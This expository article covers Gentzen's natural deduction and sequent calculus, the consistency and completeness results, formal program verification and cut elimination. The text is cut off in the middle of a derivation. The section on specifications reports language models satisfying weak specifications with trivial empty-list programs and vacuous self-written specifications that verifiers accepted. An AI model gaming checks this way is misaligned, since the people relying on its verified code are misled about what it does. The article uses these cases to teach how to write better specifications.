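# Natural deduction, sequent calculus and the machine-checked verification of software and AI components

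## What a formal proof and a verified program are

Natural deduction and the sequent calculus are two systems for writing proofs so exactly that a machine can check every step. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen (1909–1945) published both systems in 1934 and 1935, together with a theorem now called cut elimination. Today's proof-checking programs descend from his systems. Engineers use these programs to prove that other software does what it should, a practice called formal verification, and some have begun to apply it to software that contains trained neural networks. Gentzen did not design his systems with machines in mind. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Gentzen, Gerhard* (2008), he took his doctorate at twenty-three, then became an assistant to the mathematician David Hilbert, and wanted a logic closer to the way mathematicians actually reason.

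### Formulas and derivations

A formula is a statement in a symbolic language with fixed rules of grammar. The smallest formulas attribute a property to something. For example, L(a) might stand for "Ana's train was late". The four usual connectives, ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), → ("if … then") and ¬ ("not"), build larger formulas from smaller ones. The quantifiers ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("there is an x") express generality.

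Suppose a railway company has two policies. Every passenger whose train was late gets a refund, and every passenger who gets a refund receives an email. It follows that every passenger whose train was late receives an email. Most people would justify this by picking any passenger, say Ana, and assuming that her train was late. Then she gets a refund, so she receives an email. The argument uses nothing about Ana except that her train was late, so it applies to every passenger whose train was late.

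With R for "gets a refund" and E for "receives an email", the argument becomes a derivation, a tree of formulas in which each step follows from those above it by a stated rule:

```
             ∀x (L(x) → R(x))
             ----------------
  [L(a)]       L(a) → R(a)        ∀x (R(x) → E(x))
  ------------------------        ----------------
            R(a)                     R(a) → E(a)
            ------------------------------------
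                           E(a)
                       -----------
                       L(a) → E(a)
                    ----------------
                    ∀x (L(x) → E(x))
```

The two policies are the premises. The formula in brackets is an assumption, which the reasoner makes for the sake of argument and later gives up, so the formula L(a) → E(a) holds whether or not Ana's train was late. Each horizontal line marks the use of an inference rule, a pattern that permits a step based only on the shape of the formulas. The step to R(a), for instance, uses modus ponens, the rule that one may infer B from A and A → B. Because the rules depend only on shape, a computer, or a person who knows nothing about trains, could check the whole tree.

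In *Investigations into Logical Deduction* (1969), the English translation of his thesis, Gentzen defined derivations as trees of this kind. He conceded that trees differ from mathematical practice in two ways. Mathematicians write their statements in a single sequence, and they reuse a result as often as they like, whereas a formula in a tree can be used only once and has to be derived again for each further use.

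### Logic before Gentzen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory* credits Gottlob Frege with the idea, in 1879, that a finite list of principles could cover all correct inference. Bertrand Russell combined Frege's logic with Giuseppe Peano's notation, and the system of *Principia Mathematica*, which he wrote with Alfred North Whitehead between 1910 and 1913, became the standard. Hilbert and his student Wilhelm Ackermann gave the approach its textbook form in 1928.

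All these systems have many axioms and very few rules. The axioms express basic logical truths, and one obtains further truths from them mainly by modus ponens. There is no step at which one assumes something and sees where it leads. The cost shows up even in trivial cases. A typical system of this type, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* sets out in full, has twelve axiom patterns and three rules, and a proof in it that P implies P takes five lines:

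1. P → (P → P), by the axiom pattern A → (B → A)
2. (P → (P → P)) → ((P → ((P → P) → P)) → (P → P)), by the pattern (A → B) → ((A → (B → C)) → (A → C))
3. (P → ((P → P) → P)) → (P → P), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2
4. P → ((P → P) → P), by the pattern A → (B → A) again
5. P → P, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4

Someone allowed to make assumptions would prove P → P by assuming P, deriving P from that assumption, and concluding P → P. Gentzen complained that the existing formalisation of logic was "rather far removed from the forms of deduction used in practice", though he granted that it had considerable formal advantages. One is that a theorem about all possible proofs is easier to establish when there are only two or three rules. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski independently published a system based on temporary assumptions in the same year as Gentzen, according to the Stanford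 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021).

### Hilbert's programme and Gödel's theorem

Hilbert wanted to prove theorems about all possible proofs. A system is consistent if no statement can be derived in it along with its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because the usual rules allow one to derive anything from A and ¬A. By the early 1920s mathematicians had reason to worry about consistency. Russell had found a paradox in Frege's foundation of arithmetic, and the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer was attacking the ordinary ways of reasoning about infinite collections.

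According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert replied that mathematicians should first formalise all of mathematics as a system of axioms and rules. They should then prove the system consistent using only "finitary" methods, meaning elementary reasoning about finite strings of signs. The plan was attractive because a derivation is a finite string of signs even when it is about infinite objects, so one might justify talk of the infinite without relying on it. Zach (2026) argues in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* that the infinite later re-entered through the consistency proofs themselves.

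Early consistency proofs were proofs about proofs, checked by hand, and some of the best logicians alive got them wrong. Ackermann published one in 1924 that contained an error. In 1928 Hilbert announced that his collaborators had settled the consistency of number theory, but John von Neumann later found a counterexample to the procedure on which Ackermann's newer proof rested.

In the meantime Kurt Gödel had shown that the plan could not work as Hilbert conceived it. He proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A system with other principles may prove the first system's consistency, but if it also contains enough arithmetic, it cannot prove its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* treats the theorem at length.

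The finitary methods then in use all seemed to be formalizable within the systems they were supposed to prove consistent, so they could not suffice. In 1936 Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic using a principle that goes beyond arithmetic. Every later assurance about a logic has also rested on some further assumption.

### Soundness, completeness and the excluded middle

A railway's rulebook may be free of contradictions and still be false in every line. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency, and defining it requires separating what is derivable from what is true. An argument is valid if no interpretation of its symbols makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The refund argument is valid because no reading of L, R and E does this. A logic is sound if every derivable argument is valid, and complete if every valid argument is derivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia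 of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves both properties for the standard system. A proof checker or verifier is also called sound if it accepts only what is true.

"Complete" also has a second meaning. A set of axioms is complete if, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation is derivable. Gödel proved in 1929 that the rules of predicate logic are complete in the first sense, that they miss no valid argument. His first incompleteness theorem, a year later, shows that consistent axioms for arithmetic are never complete in the second sense, so the two results do not conflict.

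Standard logic is also called classical, to distinguish it from the intuitionistic logic that grew out of Brouwer's criticism. They differ over the law of excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, which classical logic accepts for every A. An intuitionist asserts "A or B" only with a method for establishing one of the two. For example, a classical mathematician accepts that there either is or isn't a pair of primes two apart beyond some enormous number n, while an intuitionist objects that nobody knows a general way to find out which. The conjecture that such pairs never run out was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese outlet 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 had lowered the best proven bound on infinitely recurring gaps between primes to 186. A proof of the conjecture would settle this example but would not answer Brouwer's objection, because he doubted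 the general assumption that every mathematical problem has a solution.

An advantage of the stricter, intuitionistic logic is that one can extract a proof of A or a proof of B from any proof of "A or B" that uses no assumptions. Gentzen built a classical and an intuitionistic version of each of his calculi.

### Testing a program and proving it

A program is also a text with an exact meaning, so we can state and derive formulas about it. A program's specification is the formula that states what the program is supposed to do. Sorting is the usual first example, and *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, works through it in the proof assistant Rocq (then named Coq). The program sorts a list of numbers by setting the first number aside, sorting the rest, and inserting the first where it belongs.

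The textbook tests the program once, on the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, and the result is in order. More runs would give more confidence, but there are over 10⁹⁶ different lists of just ten 32-bit numbers. A proof covers every list by an argument about length. The empty list is in order. If the program sorts every list of length n, then it sorts every list of length n + 1, because inserting a number at its proper place in an ordered list leaves the list in order. So it sorts lists of every length. In his slides *Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, draws the same contrast for a much larger program, which he describes as proved for every possible input rather than tested.

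The catch is in the word "correctly". Suppose the specification is only that the output must be in increasing order. *claimcheck* (2026) points out that a program which ignores its input and always returns an empty list then passes, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The textbook's specification therefore has two clauses, for every list l:

sorted(sort(l)) ∧ permutation(l, sort(l))

The second clause requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

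Gaps like this occur in practice, and AI systems that write code find them. One task in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification did mention the input. It required that, for every x, x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A language model wrote a program that always returns the empty list and proved that it meets this specification. No x is in an empty list or occurs once in it, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every x, and the condition holds. The specification had "occurs once in the result" on the wrong side of the "exactly when".

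A model that writes its own specification can fail in the same way. One task in *VeriContest* (2026) was to find the first and last position of a number in a sorted array. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a specification that did not relate the result to the array or the number, and the verifier accepted the code. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification, but its proof failed. Counting successful verifications would therefore rank the worse attempt higher.

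Some checks can help find mistakes in a specification. The tool in *SpecAgent* (2026) in effect checks whether the specification alone guarantees that two calls of a function on the same input return the same result. If the only clause is "the output is in order", it does not, because for the input 3, 1 both the empty list and 1, 3 are allowed. Adding the permutation clause leaves only one possible result. This check catches vague specifications but not precise ones that are wrong, such as "always return the empty list". *claimcheck* has a language model translate the formal specification back into English without seeing the original request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to find sorting in whatever it reads next. An earlier edition of Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* states that one can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification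 is the right one. The textbook's remedy is to define "sorted" in two different ways and prove that the definitions agree.

A specification can also be correct but incomplete. The textbook contains no proof of how long its program takes or how much memory it needs.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. A recent proof in pure mathematics shows how small this base can be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Without reading all 17 million lines, the communities had confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics,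 that the code compiled, that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms.

We still have to trust one short definition that experts have read, three axioms, the checkers, and the machines they run on. An error in one checker would do no harm unless all the others shared it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, "relative to set theory". The qualification is needed because proving a checker sound also proves its logic consistent, which by Gödel's theorem requires assumptions from outside that logic.

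Verified software needs a larger trusted base. The sorting theorem is about a function in Rocq's language. Running that function requires a compiler to translate it into machine code and a processor to execute the code, and each is trusted unless it has been verified too. Verifying a program that interacts with disks, networks or users also requires assumptions about how they behave.

### Neural networks

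A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers called weights. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The next layer does the same with those outputs. For an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of pixels and the outputs are scores for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and so on. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. It starts from random values and adjusts them over many rounds to reduce the error on a set of examples.

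Once training stops, the network is as definite a mathematical object as the sorting function. In principle one can prove things about it. Here is a very small one, with two inputs and two weights:

f(x, y) = w · max(0, x − y) + v · y

If w and v are both 1, the network returns the larger of its inputs. The proof has two cases. When x ≥ y, the result is (x − y) + y = x, and otherwise it is 0 + y = y. Training would more likely produce values close to 1 than exactly 1, say w = 0.998 and v = 1.001, and the theorem is then false. For inputs between 0 and 1, one can still prove that the result is within 0.002 of the larger input. This bound fails for unbounded inputs because the error grows with the inputs.

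Both theorems are possible only because "the larger of two numbers" is easy to write down. No comparable formula over pixel values is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian, so engineers train a network on labelled photographs instead. The labels fix the desired answer for finitely many images. A low error rate on further images is a test result, with the usual limits of testing, and the weights contain no statement of what the network is for.

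So people usually try to prove a narrower claim about a trained network, one that they can write down. A common choice is robustness. A network is robust around a given input if its decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance. A network that misclassifies an image of a pedestrian as a lamp post can still be robust around that image if it makes the same error on every nearby image.

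## Gentzen's two systems and one theorem proved in both

Proofs about a sorting function or a trained network need a fixed list of permitted steps. Gentzen's thesis contains four such lists, the natural deduction systems NJ and NK and the sequent calculi LJ and LK. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history of proof theory, K stands for *klassisch* and J for *intuitionistisch*, which older German printing wrote with a capital J. L stands for "logistic", Gentzen's word for calculi like Hilbert's, in which every line is a logical truth by itself. Von Plato (2012), in *Gentzen's proof systems*, describes natural deduction and sequent calculus as byproducts of Gentzen's attempt to prove arithmetic and analysis consistent.

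### The rules of natural deduction

In natural deduction, an introduction rule (I) states what one needs in order to conclude a formula with a given connective. An elimination rule (E) states what one may conclude from such a formula. In modern notation, these are the NJ rules for "and", "if … then", "or" and falsity:

```
  A     B              A ∧ B          A ∧ B
 --------- ∧I          ----- ∧E       ----- ∧E
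   A ∧ B                 A              B

   [A]
    ⋮
    B                  A     A → B
 ------- →I            ----------- →E
  A → B                     B

[A]   [B]

⋮     ⋮
    A              B          A ∨ B     C     C
 ------- ∨I     ------- ∨I    ----------------- ∨E
  A ∨ B          A ∨ B                C

    ⊥
   --- ⊥E
    C
```

⊥ stands for falsity, a statement that is never true, and the rule ⊥E permits any conclusion from it. Negation needs no rules of its own, because one can read ¬A as short for A → ⊥.

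Square brackets again mark assumptions that a step discharges, or gives up, as the step to L(a) → E(a) did in the refund example. A single step may discharge several copies of an assumption, or none. The rule ∨E is proof by cases. Suppose Ana's train was late or cancelled, lateness leads to a refund, and cancellation does too. Then we can conclude that she gets a refund without knowing which happened.

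Gentzen remarked that the introduction rules serve as definitions of the connectives and the elimination rules only draw out the consequences of those definitions. For example, one may introduce A → B after deriving B from A, so the elimination rule lets one infer B, and nothing more, from A → B and A.

Here is a derivation of a very simple theorem, that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A:

```
  [A ∧ B]        [A ∧ B]
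  ------- ∧E     ------- ∧E
     B              A
     ---------------- ∧I
          B ∧ A
   ------------------- →I
   (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A)
```

The derivation starts from the assumption A ∧ B, and ∧E extracts B from it. Each formula in a tree can be used only once, so extracting A requires a second copy of the assumption. Then ∧I combines the two parts into B ∧ A. Finally, →I discharges both copies, so the theorem depends on no assumptions.

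### Quantifiers and the variable condition

The quantifiers have rules of the same two kinds. In these rules t may be any name or variable, while a must be a variable that meets a special condition:

```
   F(a)                ∀x F(x)
 --------- ∀I          ------- ∀E
  ∀x F(x)               F(t)

                                   [F(a)]
                                     ⋮
   F(t)                ∃x F(x)       C
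 --------- ∃I          ----------------- ∃E
  ∃x F(x)                      C
```

∀I generalises from an arbitrary object to all objects, and the variable condition defines "arbitrary" precisely. For ∀I, a must not occur in ∀x F(x) or in any assumption on which F(a) still depends. For ∃E, a must not occur in ∃x F(x), in C, or in any assumption on which C depends other than F(a) itself.

Without the condition, one could "prove" that if Ana's train was late, then every passenger's train was:

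```
      [L(a)]
     --------- ∀I   (not allowed)
      ∀x L(x)
  ----------------- →I
   L(a) → ∀x L(x)
```

The first step breaks the rule because L(a) is an undischarged assumption that mentions a. The refund derivation in the previous section also ends with ∀I, but there →I has already discharged L(a), and the two company policies do not mention Ana.

The condition also prevents a less obvious mistake. If every passenger boarded some train, it does not follow that there is one train they all boarded. Write T(x, y) for "x is a train that y boarded". From ∀y ∃x T(x, y) we get ∃x T(x, b) for a passenger b, and we may then assume T(a, b) for some train a. We may not generalise from b to all passengers and conclude ∀y T(a, y), because b occurs in the assumption T(a, b). The converse inference, from one train that everybody boarded to a train for each passenger, is correct, and Gentzen used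 a formula of that form as one of his opening examples.

### Why Gentzen needed a second system

All the rules so far belong to NJ, the intuitionistic system. To get the classical system NK, Gentzen allowed derivations to start from any formula of the form A ∨ ¬A. He could instead have added a rule for inferring A from ¬¬A. He noted that this rule would not fit the pattern either, because it adds a way of eliminating negation that does not follow from the rule for introducing it.

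This irregularity limited what Gentzen could prove. He showed that every derivation in NJ has a normal form, free of detours in which one step introduces a connective and the next eliminates it. Von Plato (2014), in *Gentzen's Proof of Normalization for Natural Deduction*, reports that Gentzen could not prove this for NK and developed the classical sequent calculus to cover the missing case. In 1965 Dag Prawitz did prove a normal-form theorem for a classical natural deduction system without ∨ and ∃, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

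### Jaśkowski's boxes

Jaśkowski had arrived at natural deduction from a different question. In seminars in 1926, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz observed that mathematicians do not argue from logical axioms but make assumptions and see where they lead. He asked whether a formal system could work this way and still yield the same theorems. Hazen and Pelletier (2014), in *Gentzen and Jaśkowski Natural Deduction*, recount that Jaśkowski presented an answer at a congress in Lvov in 1927 but published it in full only in 1934. A long footnote in that paper describes his earlier method, which was to draw a box around everything that depends on an assumption. Frederic Fitch's textbook of 1952 reduced the box to a line down its left side, and most elementary textbooks now do something similar. In that style, the theorem about swapping a conjunction looks like this:

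```
1  | A ∧ B                  assumption
2  | B                      from 1, ∧E
3  | A                      from 1, ∧E
4  | B ∧ A                  from 2 and 3, ∧I
5  (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A)        from 1–4, →I
```

Lines 2 and 3 both cite line 1, which had to appear twice in the tree. If each line of a proof uses the line before it twice, then after thirty steps a tree contains over a billion copies of the first line. Hazen and Pelletier therefore recommend the linear form for big derivations, such as the verification of a complex computer program. When Gentzen came across Jaśkowski's work in 1936, he called the linear arrangement a liberation from "the straitjacket of the tree form". But trees are easier to take apart and recombine, and von Plato suggests that doing so was the central component of Gentzen's results about his calculi.

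Hazen and Pelletier also object that the trees misrepresent reasoning. Taken by itself, the ∀I step appears to infer that everyone has a property because one individual has it, which is invalid. The absence of certain assumptions justifies the step, but in a tree the reader has to look for those assumptions among the leaves. A box makes them visible, as does a sequent, which lists its assumptions on every line.

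### The rules of the sequent calculus

Gentzen wanted each line of a derivation to be true unconditionally, so when a formula B depends on assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ, he wrote A₁, …, Aₙ ⇒ B. The comma and the arrow are punctuation, not connectives. The single formula (A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → B would also make the assumptions explicit, but its extra occurrences of ∧ and → would need extra rules and spoil the pairing of introductions and eliminations.

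He also allowed several formulas on the right. The general sequent Γ ⇒ Δ, where Γ and Δ are lists of formulas, means that if every formula in Γ holds, then at least one formula in Δ holds. If Γ is empty, it means that at least one formula in Δ holds, and if Δ is empty, it means that the formulas in Γ cannot all hold.

Every derivation starts from initial sequents of the form A ⇒ A. Modern presentations such as De and van der Giessen (2024), in *Introduction to Proof Theory*, also have an initial sequent for falsity, which in its simplest form is ⊥ ⇒. The structural rules and cut do not mention any connective:

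```
    Γ ⇒ Δ                        Γ ⇒ Δ
 ------------ weakening       ------------ weakening
   A, Γ ⇒ Δ                     Γ ⇒ Δ, A

  A, A, Γ ⇒ Δ                  Γ ⇒ Δ, A, A
 ------------- contraction    ------------- contraction
   A, Γ ⇒ Δ                     Γ ⇒ Δ, A

  Γ, B, A, Π ⇒ Δ               Γ ⇒ Δ, B, A, Λ
 ---------------- exchange    ---------------- exchange
  Γ, A, B, Π ⇒ Δ               Γ ⇒ Δ, A, B, Λ

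  Γ ⇒ Δ, A      A, Π ⇒ Λ
 ------------------------ cut
       Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ
```

Weakening adds an unneeded formula, contraction merges two copies of a formula, and exchange changes the order of formulas. De and van der Giessen compare these structural rules to resource management in a program, which may discard a resource, duplicate it, or use resources in any order. Cut lets a proof use a lemma. For example, it derives L(a) ⇒ E(a) from L(a) ⇒ R(a) and R(a) ⇒ E(a), removing the refund R(a). Gentzen's main theorem is that anything provable with cut is also provable without it.

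The remaining rules introduce a connective or quantifier, either on the left (L) or on the right (R):

```
   A, Γ ⇒ Δ             B, Γ ⇒ Δ
 -------------- ∧L    -------------- ∧L
  A ∧ B, Γ ⇒ Δ         A ∧ B, Γ ⇒ Δ

  Γ ⇒ Δ, A     Γ ⇒ Δ, B
 ----------------------- ∧R
      Γ ⇒ Δ, A ∧ B

  A, Γ ⇒ Δ     B, Γ ⇒ Δ
 ----------------------- ∨L
      A ∨ B, Γ ⇒ Δ

   Γ ⇒ Δ, A             Γ ⇒ Δ, B
 -------------- ∨R    -------------- ∨R
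  Γ ⇒ Δ, A ∨ B         Γ ⇒ Δ, A ∨ B

  Γ ⇒ Δ, A     B, Π ⇒ Λ         A, Γ ⇒ Δ, B
 ----------------------- →L    -------------- →R
   A → B, Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ           Γ ⇒ Δ, A → B

   Γ ⇒ Δ, A                      A, Γ ⇒ Δ
 ------------ ¬L               ------------ ¬R
  ¬A, Γ ⇒ Δ                     Γ ⇒ Δ, ¬A

   F(t), Γ ⇒ Δ                   Γ ⇒ Δ, F(a)
 ---------------- ∀L           ---------------- ∀R
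  ∀x F(x), Γ ⇒ Δ                Γ ⇒ Δ, ∀x F(x)

   F(a), Γ ⇒ Δ                   Γ ⇒ Δ, F(t)
 ---------------- ∃L           ---------------- ∃R
  ∃x F(x), Γ ⇒ Δ                Γ ⇒ Δ, ∃x F(x)
```

The variable condition is now easier to state. In ∀R and ∃L, a must not occur in the lower sequent. The false proof about Ana's train would have to pass from L(a) ⇒ L(a) to L(a) ⇒ ∀x L(x). This step is illegal because a occurs in the lower sequent, which is all one needs to check.

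These are the rules of LK, the classical calculus. LJ, the intuitionistic calculus, has the same rules, except that no sequent may have more than one formula on the right.

### The swapped conjunction in LJ

The theorem from the natural deduction example has this derivation in LJ:

```
    B ⇒ B              A ⇒ A
 ----------- ∧L     ----------- ∧L
  A ∧ B ⇒ B          A ∧ B ⇒ A
  ---------------------------- ∧R
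         A ∧ B ⇒ B ∧ A
    ----------------------- →R
     ⇒ (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A)
```

The two derivations match step by step. To form B ∧ A, natural deduction uses ∧I and LJ uses ∧R. Natural deduction then discharges the assumption A ∧ B with →I, while LJ moves it across the sequent arrow with →R. The two uses of ∧E correspond to the two uses of ∧L, but in the reverse direction. Natural deduction starts with A ∧ B and takes it apart, whereas LJ starts with B ⇒ B and derives A ∧ B ⇒ B, since B follows from A ∧ B if it follows from B.

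Gentzen gave a procedure for turning any NJ derivation into an LJ derivation. It replaces each formula with a sequent that has the formula on the right and its assumptions on the left. Introductions become right rules, sometimes with a few structural steps, and eliminations become left rules combined with a cut. For example, suppose a long argument from assumptions Γ ends in A ∧ B and the next step extracts B. The procedure derives A ∧ B ⇒ B with ∧L, then cuts it against Γ ⇒ A ∧ B to get Γ ⇒ B. The short derivation above needs no cut because its A ∧ B is only an assumption.

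The procedure also handles the discharge of any number of copies of an assumption. If →I discharges two copies, the LJ derivation needs a contraction before →R. If it discharges none, the derivation needs a weakening to add the missing formula on the left. These are separate steps in the sequent calculus, but natural deduction builds them into the discharge rule.

### "A or not A" in LK

The law of excluded middle, which NK simply assumes, has a derivation in LK:

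```
       A ⇒ A
   -------------- ¬R
      ⇒ A, ¬A
  ---------------- ∨R
   ⇒ A, A ∨ ¬A
  ---------------- exchange
   ⇒ A ∨ ¬A, A
 ------------------- ∨R
  ⇒ A ∨ ¬A, A ∨ ¬A
 ------------------- contraction
      ⇒ A ∨ ¬A
```

The important line is the second, ⇒ A, ¬A, which means that at least one of the two formulas holds but doesn't specify which. Each formula then becomes A ∨ ¬A in a separate step, and contraction merges the two copies.

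In LJ this derivation fails at its first step, because ⇒ A, ¬A has two formulas on the right. Gentzen showed that no other derivation can succeed. By his main theorem, it is enough to consider derivations without cut. The empty sequent amounts to a contradiction and has no such derivation, so the last step cannot be a weakening of it. The last step must then be ∨R, from either ⇒ A or ⇒ ¬A. No rule yields ⇒ A when A is a bare letter. The sequent ⇒ ¬A could only come from A ⇒, which could only come from A, A ⇒, and so on, without ever reaching an initial sequent.

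LK also proves that A follows from its double negation, since one more step, ¬L, turns ⇒ A, ¬A into ¬¬A ⇒ A. LJ cannot prove this sequent, but it can prove the converse. Applying ¬L to A ⇒ A gives ¬A, A ⇒, and applying ¬R then gives A ⇒ ¬¬A. Every sequent in this proof has at most one formula on the right, as LJ requires.

Classical and intuitionistic logic differ by an additional starting formula in natural deduction, and by the number of formulas allowed to the right of the arrow in the sequent calculus. To prove that these two distinctions agree, Gentzen converted derivations in a Hilbert-style system into NJ, from NJ into LJ, and from LJ back into the Hilbert-style system, and then did the same for the classical versions. For each logic, the three systems therefore prove the same theorems. Franks points out in *Cut as Consequence* that the classical Hilbert-style system was already known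 to be sound and complete, so Gentzen could have concluded at once that NK and LK are too, but he never raised the question in his thesis.

### Ketonen's rules and search from the bottom up

The rules so far allow one to check a derivation, but finding one is a different problem. Gentzen described a method for formulas without quantifiers. One lists every sequent that could occur in a cut-free derivation of the goal, allowing at most three copies of each formula on a side so that the list is finite. One marks the initial sequents, then repeatedly marks any sequent that follows from marked ones by a single rule, until the goal is marked or no more sequents can be. Gentzen offered this only as "a possibility in principle".

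It is more practical to start with the goal and work upwards, asking at each line which rule could have produced it. With Gentzen's own rules, this involves guessing. If the goal is A ∧ B ⇒ B ∧ A and one tries ∧L first, one has to choose which half of A ∧ B to keep. Either choice fails, because neither A nor B alone implies B ∧ A. The derivation above succeeds because it applies ∧R lower down, before any choice between the halves.

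Oiva Ketonen, a Finnish student who had gone to Göttingen in 1938 to learn proof theory from Gentzen, removed the guesswork for classical propositional logic in his thesis of 1944. He replaced three of the rules:

```
  A, B, Γ ⇒ Δ               Γ ⇒ Δ, A, B
 -------------- ∧L         -------------- ∨R
  A ∧ B, Γ ⇒ Δ              Γ ⇒ Δ, A ∨ B

  Γ ⇒ Δ, A     B, Γ ⇒ Δ
 ----------------------- →L
      A → B, Γ ⇒ Δ
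```

With these changes, every rule for a connective is invertible, which means that if the lower sequent is derivable, so are the upper ones. For ∧L, this follows from cutting the derivable sequent A, B ⇒ A ∧ B against A ∧ B, Γ ⇒ Δ, which gives A, B, Γ ⇒ Δ. Applying a rule upwards therefore never turns a derivable goal into an underivable one, and the order of the steps does not affect whether the search succeeds.

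For the swapped conjunction, →R read upwards gives A ∧ B ⇒ B ∧ A, then ∧L gives A, B ⇒ B ∧ A, and ∧R splits this into A, B ⇒ B and A, B ⇒ A. Each of these has the same formula on both sides, so the search is over. In later versions of the calculus, such sequents count as initial, while Gentzen's version would need a weakening. The law of excluded middle now takes three lines. Read upwards from ⇒ A ∨ ¬A, the new ∨R gives ⇒ A, ¬A, and ¬R then gives A ⇒ A.

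A failed search can also give a counterexample. For example, the search for a proof of the false claim that A ∨ B implies A ∧ B starts from A ∨ B ⇒ A ∧ B. Applying ∨L gives two goals, one of which is A ⇒ A ∧ B, and ∧R reduces that goal to A ⇒ A and A ⇒ B. The sequent A ⇒ B is not derivable because it contains no connectives and no formula appears on both sides. Making A true and B false therefore gives a counterexample to the original claim.

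Every step upwards removes a connective, so the search always ends, but it may take a long time because each rule with two upper sequents can double the number of branches. The method is less powerful outside classical propositional logic. The intuitionistic calculus allows at most one formula on the right, so ∨R again forces a choice between A and B, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that invertibility is more restricted there. With quantifiers, one has to choose a term t for each use of ∀L and may need the same formula again with a different t. No refinement can remove this difficulty entirely, since Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure decides, for every formula of predicate logic, whether it is provable.

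## The cut-elimination theorem, its proof and its price

Gentzen proved that any sequent derivable in either of his sequent calculi, LK or LJ, can be derived in the same calculus without cut. He called this theorem the *Hauptsatz* ("main theorem"). It applies to pure logic, in which derivations start only from initial sequents, not from axioms about numbers or programs.

Cut is the only rule that removes a formula in passing from its premises to its conclusion. The removed formula serves as a lemma. A lemma may use concepts that do not occur in the theorem it helps to prove, so it is not obvious that the theorem can always be proved without it. Gentzen's proof is a procedure for rewriting any derivation until no cuts are left.

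### Removing a cut

Suppose someone proves A ∧ B ⇒ A in a roundabout way, by first swapping the conjunction and then taking its second half:

```
    B ⇒ B              A ⇒ A
 ----------- ∧L     ----------- ∧L        A ⇒ A
  A ∧ B ⇒ B          A ∧ B ⇒ A         ----------- ∧L
  ---------------------------- ∧R       B ∧ A ⇒ A
         A ∧ B ⇒ B ∧ A
         ---------------------------------------- cut
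                       A ∧ B ⇒ A
```

The cut formula is B ∧ A. The left branch builds it from B and A, but the right branch uses only A. We can therefore cut on A instead, joining A ∧ B ⇒ A to A ⇒ A. Since A ⇒ A is an initial sequent, the conclusion of this cut is identical to its other premise, and we can delete the cut. This leaves a one-step derivation of A ∧ B ⇒ A.

At each step of the general procedure, we choose a cut with no other cuts above it. If one premise is an initial sequent, we delete the cut as in the example. If weakening has just added the cut formula C, we drop that weakening and use other weakenings to add any formulas the conclusion still lacks.

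Often the last rule above the cut has nothing to do with C. We then move the cut above that rule. Here the rule is ∧R:

```
                C, Π ⇒ Λ, A     C, Π ⇒ Λ, B
                ---------------------------- ∧R
  Γ ⇒ Δ, C           C, Π ⇒ Λ, A ∧ B
  ------------------------------------ cut
          Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ, A ∧ B

becomes

  Γ ⇒ Δ, C   C, Π ⇒ Λ, A         Γ ⇒ Δ, C   C, Π ⇒ Λ, B
  ----------------------- cut    ----------------------- cut
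      Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ, A                 Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ, B
      ---------------------------------------------- ∧R
                   Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ, A ∧ B
```

There are now two cuts instead of one, and two copies of the derivation of Γ ⇒ Δ, C, but each cut is closer to the top.

Eventually the cut formula is the one that the last rule has introduced on both sides. For a conjunction, we cut on the half that the right branch uses:

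```
  Γ ⇒ Δ, A     Γ ⇒ Δ, B          A, Π ⇒ Λ
  ---------------------- ∧R    -------------- ∧L
       Γ ⇒ Δ, A ∧ B             A ∧ B, Π ⇒ Λ
       -------------------------------------- cut
                  Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ

becomes

  Γ ⇒ Δ, A     A, Π ⇒ Λ
  ---------------------- cut
       Γ, Π ⇒ Δ, Λ
```

An implication requires two smaller cuts. The left branch shows how to get B from A, while the right branch supplies A and makes use of B:

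```
   A, Γ ⇒ Δ, B          Π ⇒ Λ, A     B, Θ ⇒ Ξ
  -------------- →R     ----------------------- →L
   Γ ⇒ Δ, A → B          A → B, Π, Θ ⇒ Λ, Ξ
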